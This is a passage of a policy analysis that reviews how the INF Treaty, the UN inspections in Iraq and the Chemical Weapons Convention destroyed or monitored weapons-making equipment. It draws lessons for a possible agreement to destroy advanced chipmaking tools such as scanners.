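| Instrument compartment | Crush or flatten | The guidance elements |
| Launch canister | Blow up, crush, flatten or cut in two | Nothing usable |
| Mechanism that raised and launched the missile | Remove it and cut every component in two | Nothing usable |
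| Launch support equipment | Remove it from the vehicle | The equipment |
| Levelling supports | Cut them off and then in two | Nothing usable |
| Vehicle chassis | Cut off the mountings and at least 0.78 metres behind the rear axle | The rest of the vehicle |

The launching mechanism and the supports had to be cut at places other than the assembly joints, as aircraft did under the CFE Treaty. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which includes a detailed commentary for the Senate, confirms that this was meant to make reassembly harder.

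The treaty treated the chassis more leniently. The Americans had to cut a Pershing II launcher's chassis in half, but the Soviet Union only had to shorten the SS-20's. Shortening made the vehicle unusable as a launcher but presumably left a heavy lorry that could do other work. It also meant less work for the owner if it ever wanted to rebuild the launcher.

Inspectors watched this work much more closely than they later watched the cutting of tanks. The owner gave at least 30 days' notice. Before work began, an inspector recorded the type and number of items and could look inside the canisters. If the owner planned to burn a stage, the inspector checked that it carried no instruments for collecting data, then watched it continuously until the fire was out. Inspectors could point out departures from the procedure to their escorts. Afterward, the leader of the inspection team and a representative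 of the owner signed a statement listing the eliminated items.

Attendance was compulsory, and this was the only kind of inspection the treaty obliged a party to carry out. The difference from the CFE Treaty makes sense, because a burned rocket stage leaves much less to examine than a severed tank hull. Attendance was also expensive. Harahan reports that early American estimates for all the treaty's inspection and escort work were up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

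Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, but only in the first six months. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from Chita and Kansk, and American inspectors observed every launch. The protocol prohibited the launching side from recovering any data except what it needed for range safety, to prevent it from using the launches as flight tests.

The INF Treaty gave each party 90 days to move its deployed shorter-range missiles and all their launchers to elimination sites. Until they were destroyed, the missiles had to be kept at least 1,000 kilometres from the launchers. When scanners are awaiting destruction, parties to a chip agreement could similarly store the projection optics far from the rest of the machine.

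### The parts that escaped destruction

Before a missile reached the elimination site, its owner could remove the nuclear device and the guidance elements, probably the most valuable parts of the weapon. The owner could put the device into a bomb or a permitted missile, or recover its nuclear material, and could use the guidance elements as spares or in other missiles. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the treaty had no provisions for counting, verifying or dismantling the warheads.

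The White House gave three reasons. Destroying these parts would be "meaningless unless the manufacture of new such items was also prohibited", and both countries intended to continue making them. Warheads are also small, so a ban on making them would have been extremely hard to verify. Finally, the United States wanted to keep the nuclear material.

Destroying China's surplus etchers would be similarly pointless if Chinese firms could keep making new ones. But the projection optics of an advanced scanner are much harder to replace, which makes them the part most worth destroying. Owners could keep those optics if negotiators copied the INF exemption and spared the precision parts.

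### What the treaty required of missile plants

Article VI banned the production of the missiles, their stages and their launchers, but did not require the parties to destroy the machinery that made them. The elimination protocol lists missiles, canisters, launchers, transporters, launch stands, propellant tanks and training dummies, but no machine tools, moulds or presses. The treaty did require the parties to eliminate "support equipment", but defined this as equipment that supported a deployed missile or its launcher.

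Article X also required each side to "eliminate" its missile support facilities, including production plants, but the word meant much less for a building than for a missile. Under the State Department's published text of the treaty, the owner had to remove any banned missiles, launchers and support equipment, eliminate any associated support structures, and stop all activity related to the banned missiles. The site then counted as eliminated once inspectors had visited or 60 days had passed since the scheduled date.

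Inspectors had no right to make that visit to a production plant, so the 60 days were enough for plants. The White House said the United States had insisted on keeping inspectors out of missile plants for national security reasons. A plant could meet all these conditions with its machinery intact and its workers building a different missile. Factories that had made only the old liquid-fuelled SS-4 and SS-5 fell outside the treaty's definition of a missile production facility.

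The treaty did at least prohibit both sides from keeping banned missiles at their listed plants after the first 30 days, so neither could claim that a missile found there later was old stock awaiting collection. Scher and colleagues' draft does not define decommissioning. If negotiators adopted a definition like the INF Treaty's, a fab could count as decommissioned with all its scanners still installed.

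### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Soviet Union's Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in the Urals, needed monitoring because it had assembled SS-12s, SS-20s and SS-23s, all now banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The SS-25's first stage looked like the SS-20's, and the two missiles' canisters were similar in size and weight. Article VI allowed each side to make one type of stage that looked like a banned one, provided that the two were not interchangeable.

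In return, the United States could station up to 30 inspectors outside the plant around the clock for up to 13 years. The first 24 arrived in July 1988. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. All vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave through a single gate, and sensors monitored the other exits.

The inspectors weighed and measured vehicles at the gate and let through any that were too small or too light to hold a missile. If the plant declared that a large vehicle carried no missile, they could look inside. If it declared a missile, they could measure the canister and use an imaging system to see the length and diameter of what it held. The best way to tell the two missiles apart was by the second stage, which was only 20 centimetres longer on an SS-25 (3.07 metres) than on an SS-20 (2.87 metres). Eight times a year the inspectors could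 also choose a canister and have it opened.

Harahan describes these openings as a deterrent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant shipped eighty canisters a year and ten contained SS-20s. Eight random openings would find at least one SS-20 about two times in three. If only one canister contained an SS-20, the chance of finding it would be one in ten. The openings were therefore useful mainly against large-scale cheating, and the inspectors depended on the imaging system to catch a single missile.

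The resemblance also meant that the Soviet Union might have hidden SS-20s at SS-25 bases. For up to three years, the United States could ask the Soviet Union six times a year to open the garage roofs at a base and display the missiles to satellites. The Soviet Union had six hours to comply.

The Soviet inspectors had an easier and less useful job at Magna, Utah. Hercules Plant No. 1 had made rocket motors for the Pershing II, but production stopped in June 1987, before the treaty was signed. The United States assembled no permitted missile with a stage resembling that of a banned one, so the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production plant for reciprocity. The inspectors monitored only that plant, which was one of several making rocket motors in a larger complex.

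Even at Votkinsk, gate monitoring could not show what workers were making or storing inside the plant, and components smaller than a missile stage could leave without further inspection. The monitoring applied only to ballistic missiles, so nobody watched the gates of cruise missile factories. It would end at both plants if, after the first two years, neither side assembled a missile with a lookalike stage for 12 months.

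The method would suit a factory that makes scanners better than one that makes chips. A fab's yearly output of AI chips could leave in ordinary vans, so weighing and measuring the traffic would achieve little. Advanced scanners are enormous, but they travel in many separate crates. Under the INF Treaty, if a missile moved in separate stages, its longest stage counted as a complete missile. A missile canister also counted as a missile unless the owner could prove otherwise. An agreement on chipmaking tools could similarly count each set of projection optics as a scanner, wherever the rest of the machine was.

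### Missiles that belonged to other states

The treaty covered only American and Soviet missiles, although several allies had their own. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IAs, for which the United States held the nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union wanted them included, but the United States refused to let a bilateral treaty cover another country's weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl resolved the dispute in August 1987 with a legally non-binding promise to dismantle the missiles once the two superpowers had eliminated theirs.

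East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria also had shorter-range missiles of types that the Soviet Union was destroying. According to Richter, these four countries and West Germany destroyed their missiles between 1991 and 2002, each by its own decision. The INF inspection system did not verify their destruction. The last of these missiles were destroyed about eleven years after the last of the superpowers' own, when East Germany and Czechoslovakia no longer existed.

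The outcome was good, but it depended on political changes that nobody could have relied on in 1987. Leaving out equipment in other countries would matter at least as much for chipmaking tools. If the United States and China agreed to destroy certain scanners, identical machines in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan would remain in use unless those governments joined the agreement or made their own promises.

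The SS-23 caused a different dispute. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* records the Soviet view that this missile had never flown the 500 kilometres that would have brought it under the general definition. The treaty covered it anyway because the United States insisted on listing it by name. If a chip agreement also listed models by name, the parties would not have to argue about whether a particular scanner exceeded a resolution threshold.

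### Rebuilding with the factories still standing

By 1991 the two sides had eliminated every declared missile of the banned class, but the treaty had left their factories free to make other weapons. Even so, rebuilding the destroyed force would have taken time. The Soviet Union began deploying SS-20s in 1977 and had 654 to destroy a decade later, so it probably built about sixty a year on average. At that rate, replacing them all would take about ten years, although a plant already building similar missiles could produce the first few much sooner. This is a rough estimate, and the Votkinsk plant might have worked faster in an emergency.

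Destroying AI chips while leaving the fabs open would follow the same pattern. Destroying scanners would go one step further back, to the equipment used to make chips, much as UN inspectors later destroyed weapons-making equipment in Iraq, but it would leave the factory that makes the scanners standing.

The treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which Russia denied, and the treaty eventually failed over this dispute. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) reports speculation among analysts that the missile resembled the Kalibr, a sea-launched missile that the treaty allowed. According to the 2019 edition, the United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and the treaty lapsed six months later.

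If the analysts were right, dismantling the old SS-20 assembly lines would probably not have prevented the violation, because Russia could have drawn on the design and production of a permitted missile. A state with permitted fabs would have a similar advantage, even if it had scrapped all its surplus equipment.

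## Weapons-making machinery in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

UN inspectors in Iraq destroyed weapons-making machinery, including rocket equipment and fermenters, along with the buildings that housed it. The INF Treaty, by contrast, banned the production of certain missiles but left the machinery in place. Much of Iraq's machinery also had civilian uses, so the inspectors had to decide which machines to destroy and which to monitor. Iraq later repaired some of the equipment they had destroyed.

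### A mandate Iraq did not negotiate

The UN Security Council adopted resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait. It banned Iraq from holding chemical and biological weapons and ballistic missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, along with their components and the facilities to research, repair and manufacture them. The resolution created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee their destruction, removal or "rendering harmless", while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with nuclear work. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM after 1999. According to its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), no international inspectors had held such powers before 1991.

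Removal meant taking an item out of Iraq's control, and rendering it harmless usually meant disabling it in place. A photograph in the IAEA Bulletin (1992) shows Iraqi workers at the Tuwaitha nuclear site pouring concrete into glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle dangerous materials. Filling equipment with concrete in this way is similar to permanently disabling a chipmaking tool.

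The UN Security Council imposed resolution 687 on a defeated Iraq under its enforcement powers, whereas states that sign a treaty choose their obligations. It kept economic sanctions in place while it waited for Iraq to comply. Inspectors could visit any site without notice, interview staff, copy records, take samples and choose where destruction would take place. The CFE and INF protocols specified exactly which cuts an owner had to make. Resolution 687 contained no such instructions, so UNSCOM decided which items to destroy and how.

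This freedom let inspectors deal with machines the Council had not foreseen when it drafted the resolution, but it also let Iraq dispute almost every step. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* recommends making a mandate as specific as circumstances allow, and describes UNSCOM's right to go anywhere at any time as an unlikely model for future inspections. The United States and China would certainly not grant each other such rights over their fabs, so inspectors under a chip agreement would have weaker powers than UNSCOM and would probably fail wherever it did.

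The Council made Iraq liable for the full cost, but Iraq refused until 1996 to sell oil on the Council's terms, so UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and donations from governments. According to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), UNSCOM had spent close to $120 million from these sources by October 1996, when its chairman warned that it might have to begin shutting down in January. After that, 0.8 per cent of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the inspections.

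### Which machines to destroy and which to tag

UNSCOM decided which machines to destroy mainly by their history. At the Al Hakam biological weapons plant, the United Nations (1996) reported, inspectors selected equipment "procured for or used by Iraq in its biological warfare programme". A fermenter bought for the programme had to be destroyed even if it had never made a weapon, and so did one bought for vaccines and later used to make toxin. Inspectors usually put numbered tags on machines that had no such history but could have served the programme, and returned to check where they were and how they were being used.

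UNMOVIC's *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003) describes the biological programme in enough detail to show how this worked in practice.

| Equipment | Connection with the weapons programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 300 pieces of equipment, instruments and accessories at Al Hakam | Bought for the programme or used in it | Destroyed |
| About 40 pieces from a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant at Al-Dawrah | Used to make botulinum toxin | Moved to Al Hakam and destroyed |
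| The vaccine plant's air-handling system | Served the building where the toxin was made | Disabled in place |
| Other fermenters, tanks, centrifuges and freeze driers at the vaccine plant | No known direct use | Tagged and monitored |
| General-purpose machinery at the Nasser State Establishment | Used to make R-400 bombs for biological and chemical agents | Left intact at a monitored site |

The machinery at Nasser does not fit the rule, since Iraq had used it to make bombs for the banned programmes. Inspectors presumably spared it because such machines are common in engineering works, and destroying a few would have done little to stop Iraq making more bombs. This looks like an informal version of the distinction between specialised and standard equipment in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993.

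A test based on a machine's history spares most of a country's industry and gives the owner a reason for each decision, but it does not measure what the machine could do next. One fermenter at the vaccine plant could be destroyed and an identical one spared because workers had filled the first with toxin and the second with vaccine, although either could have made toxin the following year. The test would help even less under a cap on chip production. A scanner that has printed forbidden chips is no more dangerous than an identical one that has printed phone processors, and the parties would need to reduce the number of scanners regardless of which ones they had misused.

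The test also gave Iraq a motive to lie about how it had used its machines. *Iraq Missile-Related Issues* (2008), an UNSCOM briefing published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that Iraq misrepresented the purpose and use of missile production machinery to save it from destruction. The briefing also reports that Iraq falsified its records of engine manufacture and testing and under-reported the components it had imported.

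Even honest records might have been incomplete. Inspectors identified the equipment at the vaccine plant largely from Iraq's declarations and its employees' memories, supported by sampling. A scanner keeps much better records of its work than a fermenter, but its owner controls those records. Rules based only on a tool's model and how many the party owned would avoid relying on records of use.

### The dispute over missile equipment in 1992

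Iraq wanted to keep machines that could do civilian work. Seven years into the trade embargo, its government complained that UNSCOM had arbitrarily destroyed many civilian factories and instruments that the country could not replace. It also cited the thousands of inspections since 1991 and the monitoring system running since 1994. Destroying a machine seemed wasteful if inspectors could watch it closely enough to know that it was making something harmless.

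The argument first became serious in February 1992, when Iraq refused to begin destroying missile production machinery that UNSCOM had selected and proposed converting it to civilian use instead. The Security Council condemned the refusal on 28 February and declared that UNSCOM alone would determine which items Iraq had to destroy. Iraq gave way in March. By April, according to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM had finished destroying the missile production tools and equipment that Iraq had initially declared, along with some of the facilities.

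Iraq's objection had some merit. Resolution 687 allowed for rendering items harmless, and conversion might have achieved that for some machines. The CFE Treaty gave owners a quota of tanks to convert. But allowing conversion in early 1992 would have meant leaving the machines with a government that was still hiding weapons, and relying on a monitoring system that did not exist. Iraq accepted long-term monitoring only in late 1993.

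The monitoring system eventually worked fairly well while inspectors were present. UNMOVIC's lessons-learned chapter credits it with halting missile projects that Iraq had been concealing in 1992 and 1993. But Iraq still managed to work secretly in 1993 and 1994 on copying the gyroscopes that guide Scud missiles, using staff and facilities that UNSCOM was monitoring. After Iraq stopped cooperating in October 1998 and UNSCOM withdrew in December, nobody checked the tagged machines for almost four years.

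### Weapons and tooling destroyed in secret

In March 1992 Iraq also admitted that it had failed to declare 85 operational missiles of the banned types, almost two-thirds of its total, and said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It had declared the other 48 in 1991, and UNSCOM had supervised their destruction. Iraq said it had also secretly destroyed more than 24,000 undeclared chemical munitions. Inspectors worked on these claims for the rest of the decade.

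Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its banned weapons under supervision. Iraq instead blew up missiles and warheads and buried the pieces in the desert, melted other items, and kept no written or visual record. In a November 1997 letter to the Security Council, Iraq explained that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody" (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008). Iraq also acknowledged choosing this method of destruction to conceal how much it had made or imported.

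Inspectors could still count the complete missiles. They dug up the wreckage and matched numbered engine components against records of the 819 missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. By 1997 they had accounted for 817. Iraq had fired, tested or otherwise used up 686, UNSCOM had watched the destruction of 48, and Iraq had secretly destroyed 83.

The machinery and parts for making missiles were much harder to account for. In July 1991 Iraq's main missile factories received orders to load their most important tools, dies and parts onto eleven trucks and hand them to two officers, whom Iraq never identified. Iraq admitted this only in October 1996, when it said it had dug up the cargo in March 1992 and destroyed it. It also said it had destroyed nine trailer loads of undamaged engine components at Al Alam, near Tikrit, and hidden a tenth on a farm. It later added that it had secretly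 reopened the pit in April and May 1992, then removed and melted the assembled components to hide from inspectors how far its engine production had advanced.

UNSCOM tried to check these claims by weight. Inspectors could account for 12 of the estimated 100 tonnes of material that Iraq said it had destroyed at Al Alam. They then looked for the ingots that five rounds of melting should have produced, and could verify only 50 of about 200 tonnes. Iraq said it had dumped some of the rest in rivers and canals, but UNSCOM could not confirm this.

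Weighing ingots was a poor way to verify what had been destroyed. An ingot does not show whether the metal came from a missile engine, a machine tool or a tractor, and even a perfect match in weight would not have shown that the most valuable tools had been melted. Melting is the most thorough form of destruction, but it leaves inspectors almost nothing to check, whereas a cut tank hull can still be checked against its serial number and the required cuts.

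Iraq made verification harder by planting pieces of ordinary warheads at sites where it claimed to have destroyed chemical and biological ones. It relied on this false evidence until February 1998. It produced a document stating that one batch of 15 warheads had been destroyed on 9 July 1991, but an aerial photograph of the site from that day showed no warheads or activity. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed missile launchers at Bismayah in July 1991, and coached interviewees to support the story. When inspectors compared the site with old photographs, Iraq changed the claimed date to October.

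Much of what Iraq said about the outcome was nevertheless probably true. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no stocks of banned weapons, as the United Nations (2004) noted in its comments on the group's report. Iraq had evidently got rid of the weapons but could not prove it, and sanctions continued while inspectors looked for the missing items. UNMOVIC later described proving a negative as "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

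An owner therefore has good reason to want witnesses. A company might scrap old etchers for ordinary commercial reasons a few years before a chip agreement takes effect, and have only a scrap dealer's invoice as proof. A rival government that knew from export records how many etchers the company had bought might suspect it of hiding them. The company could avoid this suspicion by recording serial numbers, photographing the destruction and keeping the distinctive parts until someone else had examined them.

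### Al Hakam, the animal feed plant

Iraq built the Al Hakam plant in 1988 to produce biological weapons. Foreign suppliers failed to get export licences for large fermenters, so Iraq took a line of fermenters from a veterinary vaccine laboratory (United Nations, 2005). Within about two years of the start of construction, the plant had produced more than 27,000 litres of biological warfare agent.

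When inspectors first visited Al Hakam in 1991, they found its equipment making, or trying to make, yeast for animal feed. Iraq had removed the obvious signs of the plant's earlier work. It told inspectors that the plant had always been civilian, and continued to expand it under their monitoring. A 1994 inspection report concluded that Iraq could not use the site to produce biological weapons. CBW Events cites a former official's account that the report infuriated some of the inspectors on the team and UNSCOM's analysts.

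The analysts were right. The evidence that discredited Iraq's account came mainly from outside the plant. Foreign suppliers told UNSCOM that they had sold Iraq particular types of equipment and large quantities of growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had no convincing civilian use for that much growth media. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk. After General Hussein Kamel, the head of its military industries, defected in August, it disclosed that it had put them into weapons.

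UNSCOM then supervised the destruction of Al Hakam, which took a little over a month and ended on 20 June 1996. The site covered about three kilometres by six and had about 20 large buildings. A team of 20 people from seven countries directed the Iraqi workers, who levelled every building with explosives and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems. They damaged the equipment extensively and then set it in concrete. Inspectors brought in equipment from other sites to be destroyed the same way, including 17 pieces of laboratory equipment from Salman Pak, and also had about 28 tonnes of growth media destroyed.

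Breaking the machines and then covering them with concrete was sensible. A broken fermenter doesn't work, but its owner might repair it or salvage its valves and motors. Concrete makes both much harder, and anyone trying to recover the parts would have to dig in the open at a place inspectors already knew. UNSCOM left the roads intact so that it could keep visiting. UNMOVIC's later history of the biological equipment records no attempt to recover it.

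Iraqi authorities got back furniture, air conditioners, chillers and some other dual-use equipment. This was a small concession to the case for civilian reuse, and it probably carried little risk.

The destruction of Al Hakam went well, but it began five years late. During those years Iraq kept the plant, its main biological weapons facility, in working order by describing it as something else, even as inspectors visited. A fab would be harder to misdescribe because its scanners are easy to recognize, but its owner could still misdescribe what it produced. Inspectors might then learn more from the companies that supplied its masks, memory or packaging materials than from looking at the tools, just as information from sellers of growth media revealed Al Hakam's purpose.

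### The casting chambers Iraq rebuilt

In 1984 Iraq ordered a missile called the Badr-2000 from a foreign supplier. It was meant to fly up to 750 kilometres and had a solid-propellant first stage. To make this kind of stage, workers mix the propellant as a thick paste, pour it into the motor case inside a casting chamber, and leave it to set. The chamber's depth and diameter limit the size of the motor. The supplier never delivered a working missile, and Iraq withdrew from the deal in 1989, but by then Iraq had imported casting chambers and propellant mixers.

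UNSCOM ruled that the chambers were prohibited and supervised their destruction, probably in April and May 1992. In those months, workers destroyed equipment and buildings at the three Badr-2000 plants, only partly under UNSCOM's supervision. Iraq later built facilities for missiles with permitted ranges on the same sites.

UNMOVIC found two of the chambers in use again when inspections resumed in November 2002. According to a March 2003 UNMOVIC working document hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq said it had rebuilt them and shortened them from eight metres to six. It said six metres was enough to make the motor of the Al Ubour, an anti-aircraft missile it was allowed to develop.

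The shortening suggests that workers may have cut away the part of each chamber ruined in the first destruction and refitted the rest. Other explanations are possible, but the destruction that UNSCOM's supervisors accepted in the 1990s left enough of each chamber for Iraq to rebuild. A casting chamber is a large vessel without much delicate machinery, so any country that makes rockets should be able to repair one.

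In February 2003 a panel of missile experts concluded that the rebuilt chambers could produce motors for missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres. The British Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* records that Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council the chambers were banned. Iraqi workers destroyed them again in early March, and the IAEA (2003) published a joint statement that both were now "considered totally destroyed".

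UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) found no evidence that Iraq had used the chambers to make motors for longer-range missiles. It justified destroying them on the ground that they were refurbished remnants of a banned project. This rule is useful for any agreement, because without it an owner could repair a destroyed item, put it to a permitted use and argue that it had become a different machine. For scanners, the parties could apply the rule by serial number, so that a tool listed as destroyed would be illegal in any condition and for any purpose.

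UNSCOM had destroyed the 1,200-litre propellant mixers that Iraq bought for the Badr-2000. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq repaired at least one, but had not repaired the second by the time UNMOVIC arrived. *Delivery Systems*, a technical annex to the group's work, adds that the Iraqis destroyed the restored equipment themselves and hid it before the inspectors returned in 2002. They evidently expected the inspectors to recognise it.

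Iraq's permitted Al Fatah missile needed about 830 kilograms of propellant, which a single large bowl could easily have supplied. After losing the large mixers, workers had only 120-litre bowls and had to pour four or five batches one after another. A senior Iraqi official said that the process worked well but that one motor in ten exploded while burning. UNMOVIC blamed the quality problems largely on inconsistent raw materials, so the small bowls may not have caused all the failures. Iraqi designers were also considering a long-range motor with 4,000 to 5,500 kilograms of propellant. At the same rate, it would have taken roughly 20 to 33 small batches, compared with two to four large ones.

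UNMOVIC's monitoring rules also limited mixers to 210 litres, so Iraq could not legally have used the large ones anyway. Losing the mixers still mattered because Iraq was secretly planning the long-range missile, and someone willing to break the range limit would have ignored the mixer limit too. According to one senior Iraqi developer, Iraq could have produced the missile within five years if work had continued. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the earlier destruction of infrastructure had effectively limited the project to research and development.

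The destruction was imperfect but still delayed Iraq, and losing the mixers delayed it longer than losing the chambers. The effect of destroying chipmaking tools is likely to vary in the same way. A good machine shop can replace an etcher's vacuum chamber, much as it can a casting chamber, but almost no workshop could make a scanner's projection optics. Iraq also repaired some destroyed chemical equipment and installed it in plants making chlorine and phenols. Those were civilian products, but the repairs show that even an embargoed country with fairly modest industry could return destroyed machines to use once the inspectors had left.

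### Tagged equipment after the inspectors left

The machines that UNSCOM tagged but did not destroy have a mixed record. UNMOVIC inspected the monitored biological sites in 2003 and found no evidence of banned activity. The foot-and-mouth vaccine plant, whose air-handling system had been disabled, had not operated since 1992. Leaving this equipment in place appears to have done no harm, even during the four years without inspections, though Iraq's fear of being caught when inspectors returned may be part of the reason.

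Monitoring did not keep track of some other items. At the end of 1998 Iraq removed some HMX, a high explosive with civilian and military uses, from under IAEA seals. A broken seal showed that someone had taken the explosive, but not where it had gone. When inspectors returned, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said it would be difficult to verify what Iraq had done with it.

The invasion of March 2003 removed the government responsible for the tagged machines, and looters and scrap dealers stripped many of the sites. In 2004 UNMOVIC traced missile engines from Iraq to scrapyards abroad, including 20 engines in Jordan, and found dual-use equipment there that still carried UN tags. The tags let inspectors identify the equipment but had not kept it in Iraq. The United Nations pointed out that year that the Iraq Survey Group's report did not account for what had happened to dual-use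 items generally.

Tools stored under an agreement on chips would face the same risk if a government collapsed or lost control of a region. Scrap dealers would be less of a danger than a buyer who knew what the tools were worth. Storing the projection optics in another country would help, since looters could then take only an incomplete scanner. In Iraq, nobody finished checking the tagged equipment against the inspectors' lists. UNMOVIC never returned to the country, and the Security Council ended its mandate in June 2007, according to NTI's *Iraq Missile Chronology* (2008).

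## Chemical weapons plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to get rid of their chemical weapons and the plants that made them. These plants consist largely of the same kinds of reactors, tanks, pumps and pipes that any chemical company uses. The Convention has written rules for this ordinary industrial equipment, and nearly every state has accepted them voluntarily. By contrast, the INF Treaty left missile machinery alone, and UNSCOM decided case by case which machines to destroy in Iraq. The Convention is therefore the closest legal model for an agreement on chipmaking tools.

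The Convention entered into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. By August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), 14 states had declared 97 production facilities. They had destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use. A United Nations document shows that they had finished the destruction and conversion by the end of 2018.

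The model has one large limitation. Like the INF Treaty, the Convention sets a limit of zero, which a chip agreement could rarely do.

### Specialised and standard equipment

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* classifies a plant's equipment and buildings as specialised or standard. Part V of the annex, which the OPCW publishes separately as *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, sets out what the owner must do with each.

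| Item | Examples | If the plant is destroyed | If the plant is converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised equipment | The main production line, filling machines, vessels of corrosion-resistant alloy, dedicated spare parts | Destroy | Destroy |
| Standard equipment | Ordinary chemical production equipment, fire-fighting and communications equipment | Destroy | May keep |
| Specialised buildings | Buildings that house the production line or have unusual features | Destroy | Remove the special features |
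| Standard buildings | Buildings of normal industrial construction | Destroy | May keep |

A state that destroys a plant must destroy even the fire-fighting equipment, so the distinction matters only when a state wants to convert the plant instead and keep what equipment it can.

Specialised equipment includes anything that has touched a chemical weapon agent, or would touch it if the plant were running, whatever its design. An ordinary catalogue pump is specialised if sarin has flowed through it, while an identical pump in the plant's cooling system may be standard. This test resembles UNSCOM's and would suit chips no better, because processing forbidden wafers would make nearly every tool in a fab specialised.

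The Convention's rule on spare parts is more useful. The owner has to declare the spares for specialised equipment and destroy them. Under the CFE Treaty, owners could keep most spares. An agreement that let a party destroy a scanner but keep a spare set of projection optics would be much weaker than the chemical rule.

A lighter rule applies to factories that made only the non-chemical parts of munitions. The owner must destroy equipment designed or used exclusively for those parts, such as moulds and metal-forming dies, but can convert the buildings and standard machinery. The nearest equivalent in a fab is probably the set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern of one particular chip. Destroying masks would achieve little, since the owner could have new ones made from the design files.

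### Closing a plant and then destroying it

A member has to close its chemical weapons plants within 90 days after the Convention takes effect for that country. Closing a plant means disconnecting the production equipment, cutting off its power, heating and cooling, covering pipe openings with blank plates to stop any flow, and blocking road and rail access for heavy transport. Inspectors then visit to confirm that production has stopped and to attach seals. They can return up to four times a year with 48 hours' notice. Until the plant is destroyed, its owner can maintain it only for safety and cannot replace any process equipment.

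The Convention lets each state choose its own destruction methods, whereas the CFE Treaty prescribes specific cuts to equipment. At least 180 days before work starts, the state submits a detailed plan with an inventory of everything it will destroy. The state and the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member governments, should agree on the plan at least 60 days before work starts. Inspectors attend the destruction and check each item against the inventory.

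This flexibility suits chemical plants, which differ greatly from one another, but it lets governments argue about each one. Scanners of the same model are nearly identical, so negotiators could agree on the method in advance and would have less to dispute later.

The Convention also sets an order of destruction. States must begin destroying plants for the most dangerous agents within a year and finish within ten. The timetable is based on production capacity in tonnes of agent, not the number of plants, and follows a principle called levelling out. Suppose hypothetically that one state can make 10,000 tonnes a year and another 2,000, and that both must reduce their capacity to 1,000 by the end of year eight. The larger producer destroys 4,500 tonnes of capacity by the end of year five and another 4,500 by the end of year eight, while the smaller one destroys 500 in each period. Each state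 then destroys its last 1,000 tonnes by the end of year ten.

The CFE Treaty instead required every state to remove the same share of its surplus by each deadline. Levelling out removes the larger party's lead before either side gives up its last plants, which should reassure the weaker party. Measuring capacity would also make sense for chipmaking tools, because a new scanner can print far more wafers a day than an old one.

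### Converting a plant

A state can temporarily convert a production plant into one that destroys chemical weapons. The converted plant must be no more fit for resuming production than a plant that has been closed and maintained, and it must take at least as long to reactivate. This effectively sets a minimum breakout time, although the treaty gives no number of days and does not explain how to measure them. The state must eventually destroy the plant, and the original deadline was 2007.

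Permanently converting a plant to civilian work requires approval from the full conference of member states. The applicant must justify the request, explain how it will prevent a "standby" capability to make weapons, and destroy all the specialised equipment. Afterwards the plant cannot handle chemicals on the Convention's two most restricted lists, and it needs the Council's permission to make any other highly toxic chemical. For ten years inspectors can enter at any time, see every area and take samples. The Council then decides what monitoring should continue.

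Converting a plant commits its owner and the inspectors to at least another decade of work, whereas the OPCW stops routinely verifying a destroyed plant once every item on the inventory is gone. India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC) reports that seven of the 23 converted plants are still under monitoring. Libya, which joined in 2004, destroyed one of its three plants and converted two. Iraq joined in 2009 and converted one of five. Both joined after the original deadline for conversions, so the parties had to add a provision for latecomers.

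A fab could follow the same route if its owner gave up the advanced scanners and used the building to make simpler chips. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, monitoring would end once a plant was satisfactorily decommissioned. The Convention's rule seems safer, because a converted fab would still have the clean rooms, power and trained staff needed to run advanced scanners if they were brought back.

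### Five weeks in Syria

Syria joined the Convention on 14 September 2013, three weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, prompted American threats of air strikes. The country was at war, and the normal timetable was far too slow. On 27 September the Executive Council adopted a decision, the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), which required Syria to destroy its production, mixing and filling equipment by 1 November and everything else by the middle of 2014, and to let inspectors visit any site in the country.

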